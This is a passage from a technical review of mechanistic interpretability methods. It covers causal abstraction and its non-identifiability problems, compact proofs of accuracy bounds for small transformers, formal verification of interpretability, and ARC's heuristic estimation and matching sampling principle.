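Scrubbing is good at revealing what a hypothesis leaves out, but weak against hypotheses that include too much. If someone claims that every part of the network depends on every detail of the input, the only allowed replacement for an input is that input itself, so nothing changes and the claim passes perfectly. An average loss can also hide errors that cancel out across inputs. An interchange intervention instead tests whether a specific change has the specific effect that the algorithm predicts. In their 2023 theory, Geiger and colleagues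 express both methods in terms of causal abstraction.

### Any algorithm for any network

Distributed alignment search trains $\phi$ to make the test succeed, so a flexible enough $\phi$ might succeed whatever the network does. The definition allows $\phi$ to be any reversible function on each layer, not only a rotation. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if $\phi$ may be any such function, every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that solves the task, provided that interventions insert only values that real inputs can produce and that some further assumptions hold.

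These assumptions are fairly mild. The possible inputs must be countable, as strings of text are. Every layer must produce different activations for different inputs. For every layer and every possible answer, some activations must lead to that answer. The network also needs enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold every variable of the algorithm.

The three-digit network gives a rough idea of why the theorem holds. Suppose it computes $a+b$ first, but a researcher wants to show that it computes $b+c$. No other input produces the same activations as $(1,2,3)$, so $\phi$ can identify the input from them, look up $b+c=5$, and write the 5 into a reserved coordinate. When the researcher replaces the 5 with 11, $\phi^{-1}$ only has to return some activations from which the remaining layers output 12, so the map itself carries out the algorithm.

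This trick fails on the handmade ten-weight network because different inputs can produce the same final hidden state. But such overlaps seem unlikely to prevent the trick in language models. Sutter and colleagues show that, ignoring rounding, a transformer with random initial weights almost surely maps different inputs to different hidden states.

A theorem that maps exist doesn't show whether training will find them, so Sutter and colleagues also ran experiments. In one, small networks received four vectors and had to output whether the first two were equal if and only if the last two were. The networks were right more than 99% of the time. For an algorithm that first checks both pairs, interchange-intervention accuracy fell substantially in the third layer with rotations, but not with a non-linear map. The result with rotations alone could therefore be mistaken for a discovery about where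 the network keeps this information. The most complex maps also scored over 80% on networks with random weights, which had learned nothing. However, an algorithm that first copies one of the vectors scored only about 50% with every map, probably because even the non-linear map was too small to learn it.

They repeated the test on Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million weights, using indirect object identification, the task that Wang and colleagues studied in GPT-2 small. The algorithm first works out whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA, and then picks the answer. Only the models with at least 160 million weights learned the task, but non-linear maps aligned the algorithm with models of every size, and reached 100% on models with random weights. The largest model began to learn the task around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map scored nearly 100% at every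 step, including before training.

We therefore learn almost nothing about the network from a perfect score with an unrestricted map. The dilemma in the paper's title is that researchers who allow non-linear maps may find whatever they look for, but forbidding these maps may make them miss variables that the network stores non-linearly.

### Several explanations of one network

Even without flexible maps, more than one algorithm may pass the test. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) calls an explanation identifiable if it is the only one that meets a given set of criteria, and tests whether explanations are identifiable in networks small enough to search thoroughly.

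One of these networks had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two binary inputs is 1. Different algorithms can compute XOR from simpler logical operations. One checks whether at least one input is 1 and whether both are, then combines the results. Another checks for "the first but not the second" and "the second but not the first", then whether either holds. On the input $(1,1)$, both intermediate values are 1 in the former algorithm and 0 in the latter, so the two algorithms can't both describe what the same neurons compute.

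Méloux and colleagues tried two candidate algorithms, and both achieved perfect interchange-intervention accuracy. They found 159 perfect ways to match the algorithms' variables to neurons, counting only minimal ones, meaning that no other perfect match covered more activation values. When they instead searched for circuits first and then interpreted them, they found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own, with an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, or more than 45,000 in total.

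Increasing the size of the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000 and the median number of matches from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one minimal match, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation.

These counts probably overstate the problem for realistic tasks. XOR has only four inputs apart from added noise, so there are many ways to divide a neuron's few typical activation values into a 0 group and a 1 group. Networks that computed several logical functions at once had fewer explanations, though the decline levelled off after four functions. A larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. Its circuits therefore aren't unique, but this count doesn't show how many algorithms would fit the network.

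Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that a network has a single underlying explanation. The XOR results are compatible with this view, since one of the 45,000 interpretations could be privileged in some way, but the usual tests wouldn't be able to identify it.

### What the replies concede

Researchers can avoid the theorem by restricting $\phi$ to rotations. In the largest Pythia model, the accuracy of a linear map followed the model's own performance fairly closely during training and came near 100% only at the end, as a useful test should. But a success then supports the algorithm only if we assume that the network stores the variables linearly, and Sutter and colleagues cite strong evidence that networks store some concepts in other ways. They lean towards the linear assumption but say they can't justify it formally. Their linear maps sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy on the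 task, so even a rotation may learn part of the answer. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) argues for stating such assumptions openly.

Restricting $\phi$ doesn't solve the XOR problem, because Méloux and colleagues used no rotations and matched variables directly to sets of neurons. They suggest stricter criteria, closer to the full theory of causal abstraction, under which an explanation must account for every state of the network and give a causal reason for anything it omits. These criteria would presumably eliminate some rival explanations, but might not leave exactly one. One can also choose the algorithm and its location in advance and train a network to match them, as in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021), but this doesn't explain networks that have already been trained in the ordinary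 way.

Another option is to allow non-linear maps but penalize their complexity. The Pythia results give this some support, since maps of one or two layers reached perfect accuracy on the trained model, whereas only larger maps did early in training. Anyone who chooses this option accepts that accuracy alone is not evidence and needs a rule for trading accuracy against complexity. Researchers had the same argument about probes, small classifiers that predict a variable from a network's activations, and never settled it. One candidate is a penalty based on description length. For XOR, however, simplicity did not single out one explanation, and Méloux and colleagues doubt that one extra node is a good reason to reject an entirely different account.

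It also helps to test maps on new kinds of input. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the non-linear map's accuracy was low. The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that anyone can learn it from limited data. An ordinary held-out test set isn't enough, because their maps did work on new sentences with names seen in training, even in models with random weights.

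Finally, researchers can accept several valid explanations. Méloux and colleagues note that physicists use both the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which posit different underlying entities but make the same predictions. If two algorithms both predict a network's behaviour and help people control it, perhaps nobody needs to choose between them. Accepting both means conceding that neither is known to be *the* algorithm the network uses. That is reasonable for someone who only wants to change the model's answers on familiar inputs, but much less satisfactory for someone who wants to justify trust in the model, because two algorithms that agree on every intervention so far may disagree on an untried input.

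### Association, intervention and counterfactual

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about practical success. For example, edits to a model's knowledge can fail when someone rephrases the question, and nobody can predict such failures without knowing which assumptions the method relies on. The paper recommends sorting claims by the three levels of the computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal hierarchy, in which evidence at one level doesn't justify a claim at a higher one.

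| Level | Claim about the three-digit network | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Associational | The activations at $L$ predict $a+b$ | A probe that predicts $a+b$ on new inputs |
| Interventional | Replacing the activations at $L$ changes the output as the algorithm predicts, over the tested pairs | Interchange interventions |
| Counterfactual | On this particular run, the output would have been 12 if $S$ had been 9 | An intervention on that run, and a justified account of what stays fixed |

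Tests of association and intervention can give very different results. Joshi and colleagues describe work on BERT in which a probe identified each word's part of speech with more than 97% accuracy. When other researchers removed the information that such probes use, BERT predicted words almost as well as before, which suggests that it made little use of that information.

It is harder to define what a counterfactual requires beyond an intervention. Suppose a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and someone asks what it would have answered on that run if its fifth layer had contained the activations from a sentence about the Colosseum. According to Joshi and colleagues, answering this requires inferring the background conditions of the original run, making the change, and recomputing the output with those conditions fixed. They think ordinary activation replacement only makes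 the change.

For this example, that seems too strict. A network with fixed weights does the same arithmetic every time, so one can repeat the run with the fifth layer changed and read off the answer. If the model chooses words at random, the repeat must also use the same random draws. Counterfactuals about an algorithm's variables are harder. Many different activations at $L$ may translate to $S=9$, and if they lead to different outputs, "what if $S$ had been 9?" has no single answer. The abstraction condition rules this out if it holds for all those activations, but an interchange test samples only some of them. Joshi and colleagues leave open when replacing activations is equivalent to answering a counterfactual.

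Their classification of methods is not entirely settled either. Their coding guide puts interchange interventions at the interventional level and causal scrubbing at the counterfactual level. But scrubbing also replaces activations and averages the results, and elsewhere they list it among methods that mostly provide interventional evidence.

The hierarchy also doesn't solve the XOR problem, where interchange interventions were consistent with two incompatible algorithms even though they are the right kind of evidence for an interventional claim. Joshi and colleagues therefore ask researchers to state both the level of their claim and which explanations their evidence can't tell apart.

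In a pilot study of 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of 185 claims with the methods behind them. For 53.5% of the claims, the wording could suggest a stronger claim than the method supports, as when a paper reports that a model "encodes" something based on a probe. Language models labelled the claims and agreed with one another only moderately. Reading conventional phrases more leniently lowers the figure to 47%. Joshi and colleagues warn against treating either number as a measure of how many findings are wrong, since an author who writes "the circuit" may mean only the one they found.

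## Proved bounds on performance

If an explanation of a network is right, it should help someone prove something about the network. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, turned this idea into a way of grading explanations. They aim at statements of the form

$$A(\theta)=\Pr_{x\sim D}\big[f_\theta(x)\text{ is right}\big]\ \ge\ b,$$

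which means that the network's accuracy on the distribution $D$ is at least $b$. The subtraction argument for ARC's handmade ten-weight network is a small proof of this kind, with $b=1$.

For a trained network, a computer has to do most of the work. A verifier is a program $V$ that receives the weights $\theta$ and an explanation $E$ and returns a number. It must be sound:

$$V(\theta,E)\le A(\theta)\quad\text{for every }\theta\text{ and every }E.$$

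A person proves once, on paper, that the verifier is sound. For any particular network, that proof and the record of running $V$ on its weights together prove that the accuracy is at least $V(\theta,E)$. Soundness requires $V$ to return a valid bound even when the explanation $E$ is false, so nobody can cheat by writing the network's accuracy into $E$. A bad explanation can still make the bound low.

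Gross and colleagues judge a proof by how tight its bound is, meaning how close $b$ comes to the true accuracy, and by how much arithmetic it takes to check. They don't count the time spent finding the explanation. Two verifiers need no explanation. One always returns 0, which is a sound bound and takes no arithmetic, but is useless, or "vacuous". The other runs the network on every input and returns the exact accuracy, but takes the most arithmetic. A verifier can also compromise by running the network on only half the inputs. If the network gets all of those right, its accuracy is at least 50%. In the interview *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability* (Filan, 2025), Gross treats these compromises as the baseline for having no understanding, which an explanation has to beat.

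An explanation of a network can reduce the number of cases a verifier must check if it identifies large groups of inputs that the network treats in much the same way. The verifier then checks one case per group and bounds how far the rest of the group can deviate from it. The verifier must assume that whatever the explanation leaves out is as harmful as possible. Gross and colleagues compare this to an ablation that replaces the unexplained parts with the most damaging values instead of average ones. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore think that a bound above zero will generally require an explanation that gives a causal mechanism.

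Gross thinks such a score could also help grade explanations that AI systems produce. People need a grading method that the systems can't game, and a short proof of a tight bound is hard to fake.

### The largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues tried this on a task they call Max-of-K. The network receives $K$ whole numbers from 0 to 63, drawn uniformly at random, and must output the largest. Most of the work uses $K=4$. The network is a transformer with one layer, one attention head and no MLP layers. The researchers trained 151 of them from different random starts, and their average accuracy was 99.92%.

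There are $64^4=16{,}777{,}216$ possible sequences, and running them all takes about a minute. With 20 numbers there would be about $10^{36}$ sequences, which at the same speed would take more than $10^{23}$ years.

The researchers worked out the mechanism in one network and confirmed it in the others. The attention (QK) circuit determines how much the head attends to each number, and attention grows by a factor of about 3.4 on average each time the number increases by 1. On the sequence (10, 12, 5, 11), the 12 gets about 73% of the attention, the 11 gets 21%, the 10 gets 6%, and the 5 gets almost none. The output (OV) circuit then copies whatever the head attends to, so 12 gets the highest score. The order of the numbers and the direct route that bypasses the head have little effect.

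#### The cubic proof

The first saving comes from the way attention combines numbers. Fix the largest number $M$ and the last number in the sequence, from whose position the head attends. The network prefers $M$ to a wrong answer $k$ when

$$\sum_i w(t_i)\,m_k(t_i)>0,$$

where $w(t)$ is the strength of the attention to the number $t$, and $m_k(t)$ is how much attending to $t$ favours $M$ over $k$. Each number in the sequence contributes its own term.

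Suppose $M=40$, the last number is 25, and the other two are 12 and 30. If we ignore position, the sum for this sequence is the average of the sum with two 12s and the sum with two 30s. If the network is right on both of those sequences, both sums are positive, so their average is too. The verifier therefore only has to check sequences that contain at most one value besides the largest and the last. Position has a small effect, which the verifier accounts for by assuming the worst possible order.

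The number of cases now grows with the cube of the vocabulary size, $64^3=262{,}144$, and sequence length adds only a modest factor. The resulting bound on accuracy averages 95.3% across the 151 networks, and proving it takes about four million times less arithmetic than brute force. With the same amount of arithmetic, brute force could check about one sequence in four million, which would prove an accuracy of roughly 0.00002%. Gross points out that this step takes little understanding. One only needs to know that the network gets its answer by attending to a single number, and can treat everything else as error.

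#### Cheaper proofs

The team devised 102 proof strategies, 100 of which avoid looping over every combination of three numbers and so have to use more of the explanation. Since attention depends almost entirely on a number's size, the verifier can put all numbers well below the maximum into one group and assume the worst case for what the head copies from them. It can also replace the attention circuit's table of scores with a simple pattern in which attention rises with size. This pattern is about 620 times stronger than the table's next strongest component.

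Assuming the worst about each part separately can make a bound much weaker than necessary. Suppose a score is $f(y)+g(y,z)$, where $f$ is 10 when $y=1$ and 0 when $y=2$, while $g$ is within 0.1 of 0 when $y=1$ and within 0.1 of 10 when $y=2$. The total is never below 9.9. The smallest value of $f$ is 0 and the smallest value of $g$ is −0.1, so adding them gives a bound of only −0.1. The mean+diff trick first moves the average of $g$ for each $y$, here 0 and 10, into $f$, which makes that part 10 for both values of $y$. What remains of $g$ is never below −0.1, so the bound becomes 9.9. In the Max-of-4 proofs, this trick raised the average bound from 34.9% to 70.2% with about the same amount of computation.

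| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Average proved accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | $2^{47}$ | 99.92% | $2^{30}$ |
| Cubic | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% | $2^{14}$ |
| Sub-cubic | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% | $2^{13}$ |
| Sub-cubic without the mean+diff trick | $2^{21}$ | 34.9% | $2^{13}$ |
| Simplified attention circuit | $2^{22}$ | 67.5% | $2^{12}$ |
| Simplified attention circuit with a cheaper error bound | $2^{21}$ | 31.6% | $2^{12}$ |

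The last column counts the unexplained dimensions, which are the numbers someone would still have to look up to describe the network's behaviour, assuming the structure used in the proof is right. For brute force, the count is $2^{30}$, since there are 64 scores for each of the $64^4$ sequences. Shorter proofs tend to leave fewer dimensions unexplained.

When the team applied the same strategy to all 151 networks, the bounds also tended to be tighter for those the explanation fit better, meaning those whose attention circuit was closer to the single pattern. In the clearest case, this fit accounted for 41% of the variance in the bounds.

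The results have limits even on this task. The researchers found no computationally efficient way to bound the output circuit without multiplying out its matrices, and they suspect this is because they don't know how the weights achieve the copying. They also say the proofs gave them no qualitatively new insight into the networks. The proved accuracy of 70% is also far below the measured accuracy of 99.92%.

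### Compounding structureless error

Much of that gap comes from what Gross and colleagues call structureless noise. The attention circuit's table is a product of four matrices. After the researchers remove the main pattern from each matrix, the remaining entries are small and look random. They do nothing useful, and Gross thinks deleting them from the table may even improve the network. But the verifier still has to prove that they do no harm.

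Suppose 10,000 small deviations each change a score by at most 0.001. If their signs are unrelated, they mostly cancel, and the total is typically no more than about $\sqrt{10{,}000}\times0.001=0.1$, but if they all have the same sign, it can reach 10. When the right answer leads by 3, the deviations would almost never change the answer in practice, but a verifier that uses only the bound on their sizes can't rule out a wrong answer.

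Errors can also grow as they pass through later layers. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) writes this as a rule for $\varepsilon^l$, the bound on the error after layer $l$:

$$\varepsilon^{l}=K^{l}\varepsilon^{l-1}+\delta^{l}.$$

Here $K^l$ is the largest factor by which layer $l$ can stretch the difference between two inputs, and $\delta^l$ is the new error the layer adds. If $K^l = 3$ and $\delta^l = 0.01$ at every layer, the bound after ten layers is about 295. The actual error may be tiny, because it grows that much only if it points in the most sensitive direction at every layer.

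This happened in the Max-of-4 networks when the researchers bounded the leftover part of each matrix separately. The bound on the combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, and the accuracy bound became trivial. The matrices in a network this small can be multiplied out, which would have given the real error. Larger networks have non-linear steps between their matrices, so there is no single product to compute. Finding the real error would mean considering all the ways these steps might interact, which Gross agrees is essentially the same as running every input.

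Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, human-readable reason why random errors don't build up. If they are right, we could understand a network well in every respect that matters even though no short proof of its accuracy exists.

### Attempts to reduce the error

One idea Gross described to Filan is to train the network a little further so that the noise disappears. This might work for noise that does nothing, but some of it comes from circuits that the network needs for other inputs. These circuits interfere with one another slightly, much as random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost but not exactly perpendicular. Establishing how close to perpendicular they all are requires comparing every pair, and Gross says a much faster method for random directions would require solving open problems in computer science. He would instead like to rearrange the network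 so that its directions follow a pattern with known overlaps. Another option is to prove what one can about the structured part and sample the rest, which gives up strict proof, as ARC's estimates do.

A better explanation of a network sometimes reduces the computation needed to prove a bound. Nanda and colleagues' account of modular addition did not explain how the MLP neurons contribute to the calculation. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) found in *Modular addition without black-boxes* that the neurons approximate an integral, so bounding their error takes little computation.

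*Interactions between crosscoder features*, which came out of a project Gross described in the interview, is an attempt to get the explanation automatically. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder trained on several layers at once, so one list of features describes them all. If the features don't interfere with each other, the verifier can run each feature through the network separately instead of running each text. The verifier also has to bound any interference, which Gross proposes to do pair by pair. The crosscoder in the main experiments has 1,536 features, which make about 1.2 million pairs regardless of the number of texts.

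The experiments used TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a small language model that writes simple stories. The bounds were above zero within a single MLP layer but vacuous for the whole model. The interference term was still useful as a training penalty. Without the penalty, the strongest feature accounted on average for 30% of the total strength of the features acting on a neuron. The penalty raised this to 60%, and the crosscoder reproduced the model's activations almost as well. In one penalized crosscoder, keeping only the strongest feature at each neuron preserved 63% of the performance recovered with all the features, compared with 10% without the penalty. The penalty should make later proofs easier, but attention and the steps that rescale activations between layers do not yet have an equally explicit measure.

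### Rival explanations of group operations

Compact proofs have had their clearest success so far in a dispute over how small networks learn to combine permutations. There are 120 permutations, or rearrangements, of five objects. The network receives two of them, $x$ and $y$, and must output the single permutation $x\star y$ that has the same effect as applying both in succession. With this operation, the 120 permutations form what mathematicians call a group.

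Chughtai and colleagues claimed in 2023 that such networks represent each rearrangement as a matrix and multiply the matrices. The following year, Stander and colleagues gave a different account of the same networks, based on cosets, which are equal-sized blocks that a group can be divided into. On their account, each neuron responds nearly the same way to every rearrangement in a block, and the network combines these responses to rule out wrong answers. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, argued that both teams had found real structure but missed how the neurons work together.

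Their own account is easiest to picture with four objects, since every rearrangement of four objects corresponds to a rotation or reflection that permutes the corners of a tetrahedron. Let $B$ be the set of corners, each written as a vector of length 1 from the centre. The dot product of a corner with itself is 1, and with any other corner it is $-1/3$. For a candidate answer $z$, let $g=x^{-1}\star z\star y^{-1}$, the rearrangement left over after undoing $x$ and $y$. It moves nothing exactly when $z$ is the right answer. The network's score for $z$ is approximately a sum of terms like

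$$S(g)=-\sum_{b,b'\in B}(b\cdot gb')\ \mathrm{ReLU}(a\cdot b-a\cdot b'),$$

where $a$ is a fixed direction that the network has learned.

If $z$ is right, then $gb'=b'$. The ReLU is zero whenever $b=b'$, so every remaining dot product is $-1/3$, the lowest possible value, and the minus sign makes the score as high as possible. If $z$ is wrong, $g$ moves at least one corner onto another. For almost any $a$, some dot product with a positive ReLU is then 1, which lowers the score. The same argument works for five objects, with five evenly spaced points in four dimensions.

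This account helps a verifier because the score depends on $x$, $y$ and $z$ only through $g$. An idealized network that followed the formula exactly would give the right answer the same lead on all 14,400 pairs, so a single run is enough to find it. The verifier then bounds the difference between the real network's scores and the idealized ones. A pair counts as proved if the lead is larger than this bound. The work grows with the square of the group's size, compared with the cube for brute force.

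Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on the five-object group and compared the accounts:

| Verifier | Average proved accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 100% | 2.20 seconds |
| Coset account | 0% | not given |
| Wu and colleagues' account | 50.4% | 0.75 seconds |

The bound averaged 50.4% because it was near 100% for about half the networks and 0% for the rest. The researchers inspected the failures and found that many of these networks didn't fit their account. In some, the direction $a$ varied from neuron to neuron, and in others some of the pairs of points were missing. Among the 55% of networks with neither fault, the average bound was 91.7%. The failed proofs therefore showed that the researchers understood only about half of their networks, even though all 100 had the neuron properties that the earlier teams reported.

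Stander and colleagues had tested the coset account with interventions, and the results were consistent with it. But Wu and colleagues got results in the same direction when they repeated the tests on a network for which the coset account cannot hold, so the interventions had not settled the dispute.

The 0% for the coset account is weaker evidence against it than it appears. Someone has to turn an informal explanation into a verifier, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that theirs may have used worst-case assumptions more often than necessary. Someone could still write a better verifier for the coset account. The comparison does show that the newer account is detailed enough to prove high accuracy for many networks with little computation, which nobody has so far shown for its rivals. The newer account also explains the earlier observations, because any neuron that fits it must have both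 of the properties that Chughtai's and Stander's teams described.

### Verification without explanation

It is possible to prove that a network has a property without understanding how the network works. Most formal verification of neural networks concerns robustness, meaning that small changes to an input don't change the answer. A standard method passes a range of values through the network instead of a single value.

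If ARC's handmade network receives a first number between 2.9 and 3.1 and a second between 0.9 and 1.1, its hidden state after the first number is $(h_1,0)$, with $h_1$ between 2.9 and 3.1. After the second number, the inputs to ReLU are between −2.2 and −1.8 for the first unit and between 1.8 and 2.2 for the second. ReLU sets the first unit to zero, so the second logit is at least 1.8 and the first is at most −1.8. This proves that the network answers "second" for every pair in these ranges, and the proof doesn't require noticing that the network subtracts.

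Such proofs usually cover the neighbourhood of one input, while a compact proof covers the whole of $D$. They also have the same difficulty with worst cases, because each step allows any combination of values within the units' ranges. The ranges therefore tend to widen with depth until they are too wide to prove anything. Verifiers counter this by splitting the ranges into cases, which takes more computation.

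*Provably Overwhelming Transformer Models with Designed Inputs* (2025) gives a computer-aided proof that certain inputs make a transformer's output insensitive to any further text up to a given length. The test model has only one layer, but it includes the attention, normalization and MLP steps of a standard language model.

Researchers have also begun to use verifiers to check explanations. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) search image models for circuits that provably agree with the full model throughout a continuous region of inputs. Ordinary circuit tests can't establish this because they check only sampled inputs.

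Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, apply verification to the replacement networks, such as sparse autoencoders, that researchers use to read features off a language model. They seek a bound $\delta$ on how much any coordinate of the replacement's output can differ from the original, for all activations in a region around a given sentence meant to cover its paraphrases. For a sparse autoencoder in the first layer of GPT-2, they certified a $\delta$ below 1, but that is about as much as paraphrasing changes the model's own activations. The bounds were worse in later layers, where attacks also found large errors, so the verifier's overestimation alone can't explain the poor bounds.

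Retraining a sparse autoencoder for layer 6 with a loss that penalizes the certified error reduced the bound by about 90%. Even then, only two or three of a sentence's 20 strongest features were guaranteed to remain among the strongest when the sentence was paraphrased. Some of that instability may come from GPT-2 itself, since replacing a single word with a synonym changes its predicted next word for 21% of sentences.

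Each of these guarantees covers only one layer. Ladner and Althoff say that verifiers do not yet scale to a full language model, because the ranges become too wide to be informative. They built each layer's region from sampled activations, so it may not contain every activation that a paraphrase could produce. They plan to verify each block separately and then show that everything leaving one block falls inside the region verified for the next. For layer 6 of GPT-2, a model from 2019, the verified region is still about five times too small for this.

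## Estimates deduced from the weights

A proved bound has to allow for many small errors adding up in the same direction, even if they would typically cancel. ARC gave up on proof so that it could use the typical total instead. Its researchers still reason from a network's weights, but they assume that two quantities are unrelated until somebody finds a relation between them.

### The presumption of independence

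Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, give this assumption its name. If we know the averages of $X$ and $Y$ and nothing about how they are related, the default estimate for their product is

$$\mathbb{E}[XY]\approx\mathbb{E}[X]\,\mathbb{E}[Y].$$

For two events, this means multiplying their probabilities.

Number theorists reason this way about twin primes, pairs of primes such as 11 and 13 that differ by 2. A random number up to $N$ is prime with probability roughly $1/\ln N$. Calculating how often $x$ and $x+2$ are both prime is very hard, but assuming independence gives a probability of roughly $1/\ln^2 N$. That makes about $N/\ln^2 N$ pairs up to $N$, or about 5,200 pairs up to a million. The estimate grows without limit as $N$ grows, which suggests that there are infinitely many twin primes, though nobody has proved it.

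The same argument predicts just as many pairs of primes that differ by 1. But one of any two consecutive numbers is even, so 2 and 3 are the only such pair, and the estimate has to be discarded. The known corrections for twin primes are much smaller. If $x$ is an odd prime, then $x+2$ is also odd and so twice as likely to be prime as a random number. Some smaller effects partly offset this, and the combined correction raises the estimate by about 30%. Christiano and colleagues point out that, without a proof, a new consideration could still change the twin prime estimate completely.

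This is also why estimating is much easier than proving. An estimate only has to account for relations that people have noticed, whereas a proof has to rule out all the others. Christiano and colleagues sampled from Wikipedia's 105 pages on unsolved problems in number theory and judged that they could find a convincing argument of this kind for more than 75% of the conjectures. They warn against taking that figure too seriously, because they were judging their own arguments by informal standards.

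Christiano and colleagues would like to turn this reasoning into a program, called a heuristic estimator. It would take a question and a set of arguments and always return a best guess, which later arguments could change. A proof verifier, by contrast, gives no answer until it accepts a proof or a disproof. The paper lists six properties that a heuristic estimator should have. For example, its estimate of a sum should equal the sum of its estimates of the terms, and irrelevant arguments should not change its estimates. They knew of no estimator with all six properties.

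Even an ideal estimator would sometimes become less accurate as it received more arguments. Suppose $A$, $B$ and $C$ are each 1 or −1 and we know nothing else, so the estimate for $A+B+C$ is 0. A proof that $A=1$ raises the estimate to 1. If $B$ and $C$ are both −1, the true sum is −1, and the proof, though valid, has moved the estimate further from it. Someone who chooses which arguments to present could therefore make the estimate less accurate without saying anything false.

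### Three events with a probability of one in a million

In *Competing with sampling*, ARC uses a simple example to show how much computation structure can save. A program inspects a network's output and flags it as catastrophic only if three conditions, $P_1$, $P_2$ and $P_3$, all hold. Each holds for one input in a million, and the structure of the network shows that the three are independent. The probability of a flag is then

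$$10^{-6}\times10^{-6}\times10^{-6}=10^{-18}.$$

We would need about $10^{18}$ samples to see a single flag if we treated the system as a black box. Its structure lets us estimate each condition's probability separately, which takes about $3\cdot10^6$ samples in total.

These figures are orders of magnitude, because each condition would occur only about once in a million samples. Estimating each probability to within about 10% takes 100 million samples per condition. The black-box estimate needs a similar increase, so it still takes vastly more samples.

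The answer depends on the three conditions being independent. If they always occurred together, the true probability would be $10^{-6}$, a trillion times higher. The individual probabilities don't rule this out, so the best upper bound provable from them alone is $10^{-6}$. In ARC's example, the tiny estimate is justified because somebody has looked inside the network and understood how the conditions relate. An estimate based on assuming independence without looking would be a poor basis for a safety decision.

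### The matching sampling principle

ARC conjectures that an algorithm which reasons from structure can always do at least as well as sampling, if it has the right explanation. ARC calls this the matching sampling principle.

In the formal version, $M_\theta$ is a network with weights $\theta$, or a network combined with a program that checks its output. The inputs $x$ are random bit strings, which a generating program can turn into pictures or text. The estimator $\mathbb{G}_M$ takes the weights, the advice $\pi$ and a tolerance $\varepsilon$. ARC's first attempt at the principle goes as follows.

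- For every architecture $M$, there is an estimator $\mathbb{G}_M$ such that,
- for all weights $\theta$, there is advice $\pi$ whose length is at most a constant multiple of the length of $\theta$, such that,
- for every tolerance $\varepsilon>0$, three conditions hold:
  1. $\mathbb{G}_M$ takes at most a constant multiple of the time needed to run the network $1/\varepsilon^2$ times.
  2. $\big(\mathbb{G}_M(\theta,\pi,\varepsilon)-\mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(x)]\big)^2\le\varepsilon^2\,\mathrm{Var}_x[M_\theta(x)]$.
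  3. $\mathbb{G}_M$ is mechanistic.

The right-hand side of the second condition is the expected squared error of sampling with $1/\varepsilon^2$ inputs, so the estimator must be at least as accurate as sampling in about the same time. Because of the order of the clauses, the same $\mathbb{G}_M$ must work for all weights and can't be redesigned for each network. The advice may depend on the weights, but the same advice must work for every tolerance.

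ARC limits the length of the advice partly because it hopes to learn the advice during training, using about as much compute as learning the weights takes. It also thinks this length should be enough, because it would be an "outrageous coincidence" for a network to have much more independent structure than it has weights.

#### Why match sampling and not beat it

Suppose a circuit takes 100 bits and outputs 0 or 1. A simple argument gives an estimate of 0.50 for its average output, but the true average is 0.49. About 10,000 samples would reveal the difference. The principle requires an estimator to find this difference by reasoning, in the time it would take to run those samples.

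The difference may come from correlations between parts of the circuit. ARC's smallest example is $(x_1\wedge x_2)\wedge(x_2\wedge x_3)$, which outputs 1 only if all three bits are 1 and so averages $1/8$. Treating the two brackets as independent gives $1/4\times1/4=1/16$. Advice that identifies the shared bit $x_2$ is enough to correct the error without running the circuit.

Alternatively, perhaps only the first ten bits affect the output, and the circuit outputs 1 for 49% of their 1,024 combinations purely by chance. The advice can identify the ten bits, but the estimator must still try the combinations. If it has time for only 512, it should count the rest as half ones and half zeros. Its expected squared error is then about $0.00012$, a quarter of the $0.00049$ for 512 random samples. ARC expects the advantage over sampling to be slight in some cases, as it is here. It therefore asks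 only that an estimator match sampling in every case, and hopes that one which does will do far better on trained networks, which have a lot of structure.

#### Advice that contains the answer

This first version fails because the advice can simply state the network's average output for the estimator to print.

ARC's repair is to ask many questions instead of one. The network now takes two inputs, a context $c$ and the random input $x$, and the estimator has to estimate the average over $x$ for a context drawn at random after the advice is fixed. In a chess program, for instance, $c$ could be a position and the question how often the program wins from there. The new error condition is

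$$\mathbb{E}_c\Big[\big(\mathbb{G}_M(\theta,\pi,c,\varepsilon)-\mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big)^2\Big]\le\varepsilon^2\,\mathbb{E}_c\big[\mathrm{Var}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big].$$

With a 100-bit context, a list of answers would need about $10^{30}$ entries, far more than the length limit allows. A 20-bit context has only about a million possible values, so for a network with many millions of weights, the advice could still list every answer. The repair therefore works only when there are many more possible contexts than answers that fit in the advice.

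The condition requires accuracy only on average over contexts, because requiring it for every context would be unreasonable. A context could encode an arbitrary computer program for the network to run, and the advice is fixed before the context is chosen, so it can't include an explanation of that program.

#### Finding the advice

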